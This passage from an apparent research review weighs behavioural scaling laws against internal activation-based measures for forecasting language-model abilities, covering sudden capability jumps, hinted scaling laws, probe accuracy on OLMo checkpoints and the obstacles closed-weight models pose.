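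Behavioural methods also have weaknesses. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of the cases they reviewed. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the logistic curve's error was about four times as high on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. These methods leave room for improvement, but the internal measures have not yet been shown to predict performance better.

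### Dating a sudden jump

A smooth internal measure seems most useful for forecasting abilities that appear suddenly, because it keeps rising while the benchmark score is still zero. But the forecaster also has to know the value of the measure at which the benchmark score jumps.

Suppose an internal score rises by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in compute and has reached 0.4 in the largest model so far, but no model can do the task yet. If the ability appears at a score of 0.5, it needs ten times as much compute as that model used, and if it appears at 0.8, it needs ten thousand times as much. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the ability would appear in about 2.5 years in the first case and 10 years in the second, and the trend in the score fits both cases equally well.

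As with GSM8K, researchers can locate the threshold only once some models have passed it, and by then benchmark scores are informative too. The internal measure could help earlier if a similar ability had already appeared at a known value of that measure, or if researchers understood the mechanism well enough to say what it requires. Neither condition holds for the measures in the comparison table.

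The internal measure may also jump. Holmström and colleagues found that two measures of sharing between languages rose abruptly in a 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. The 560-million-parameter BLOOM model showed no such jump, but a Qwen3 model of about the same size shows strong sharing, so a size threshold measured in one family would have been wrong for the other.

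Researchers disagree about how many sudden jumps are real. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) review the dispute in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and conclude that continuous scoring smooths out some jumps but not others. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random seed split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. At best, a curve averaged over these runs would then give the chance that a new model has the ability.

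Behavioural tests can also produce a signal below the threshold. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make a benchmark easier by showing the model part of a worked solution. Above a minimum score, they model accuracy as an S-shaped function of

$$\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3 ,$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of compute and $H$ is the amount of help. More help therefore acts like more compute. If $\beta_2$ were four times $\beta_1$, revealing half the solution would be worth a hundredfold increase in compute. Small models with hints then trace out the part of the curve that large models will reach without them.

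In one series of models, a forecast based on training runs of up to $10^{20}$ operations came within 3 percentage points of the maths score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The true score was 25.9 per cent, and a standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparison leaves out tests on which every model in the family scored zero, so it doesn't show how often the method predicts an ability that then fails to appear. Even so, these results weaken the argument that only internal measures can detect progress while benchmark scores are still at their floor.

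### What internal measures can offer

Internal measures still have some advantages. Their scores are continuous, don't depend on how a benchmark is graded, and can reveal information missing from the model's output. They can also distinguish models that all score near the maximum on a benchmark, provided the internal measure isn't saturated too.

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) make the best practical case for forecasting with probes in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. They trained probes to predict how often a model would answer a given question correctly, using only its activations on the question. Across six benchmarks, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model separated questions the model usually got right from the rest with an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.580 for a prediction based on loss.

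The successful probe was a small transformer that reads activations from every layer. A plain linear probe scored 0.581, no better than the loss. The advantage therefore came from a more complex predictor, which is harder to interpret and may do more of the computation itself instead of reading out what the activations already encode.

A probe trained on an early checkpoint still scored 0.751 on the final one. The probe doesn't forecast the final model from the early one, because it needs the final model's activations as input, but it does cut the time to evaluate a checkpoint from about 47 minutes to 3.

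The probe is also better at ranking questions than at estimating the model's average score, which is what a forecaster needs. When Liu and colleagues added noise to the model's weights, its average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe's predicted average fell only from 0.516 to 0.456, missing about 70 per cent of the drop, but its AUC stayed at 0.760. The probe may have learned which questions are hard for most models, and adding noise to one model doesn't change that.

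### Closed models

Outsiders can't compute any of these measures for most leading models, because the developers don't release the weights or give access to activations. Most developers also no longer disclose training compute, a standard input for forecasting, so Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts for leading models on release dates and Elo ratings from users' votes. Their method works for any model the public can use, including those that outsiders can't probe.

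The evidence for internal trends comes from research models such as Pythia and from open-weight families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Bangachev and colleagues studied models with at most 4 billion parameters, and they put the largest current language models at more than a trillion. Extending even a smooth trend across that gap would be risky.

Laboratories' published work on predicting large models from small ones mostly concerns loss and behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which describes using smaller training runs to forecast the full model's loss and some of its benchmark results. No laboratory appears to have published the same probe or similarity score for several sizes of a closed model.

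A laboratory could let anyone compare its model with open ones without revealing much. For mutual kNN on the standard set of 1,024 captions, it would only have to release each caption's ten nearest neighbours, a list of 10,240 numbers. Outsiders would have to trust that the list was genuine, and the laboratory would have to choose the layer in advance.
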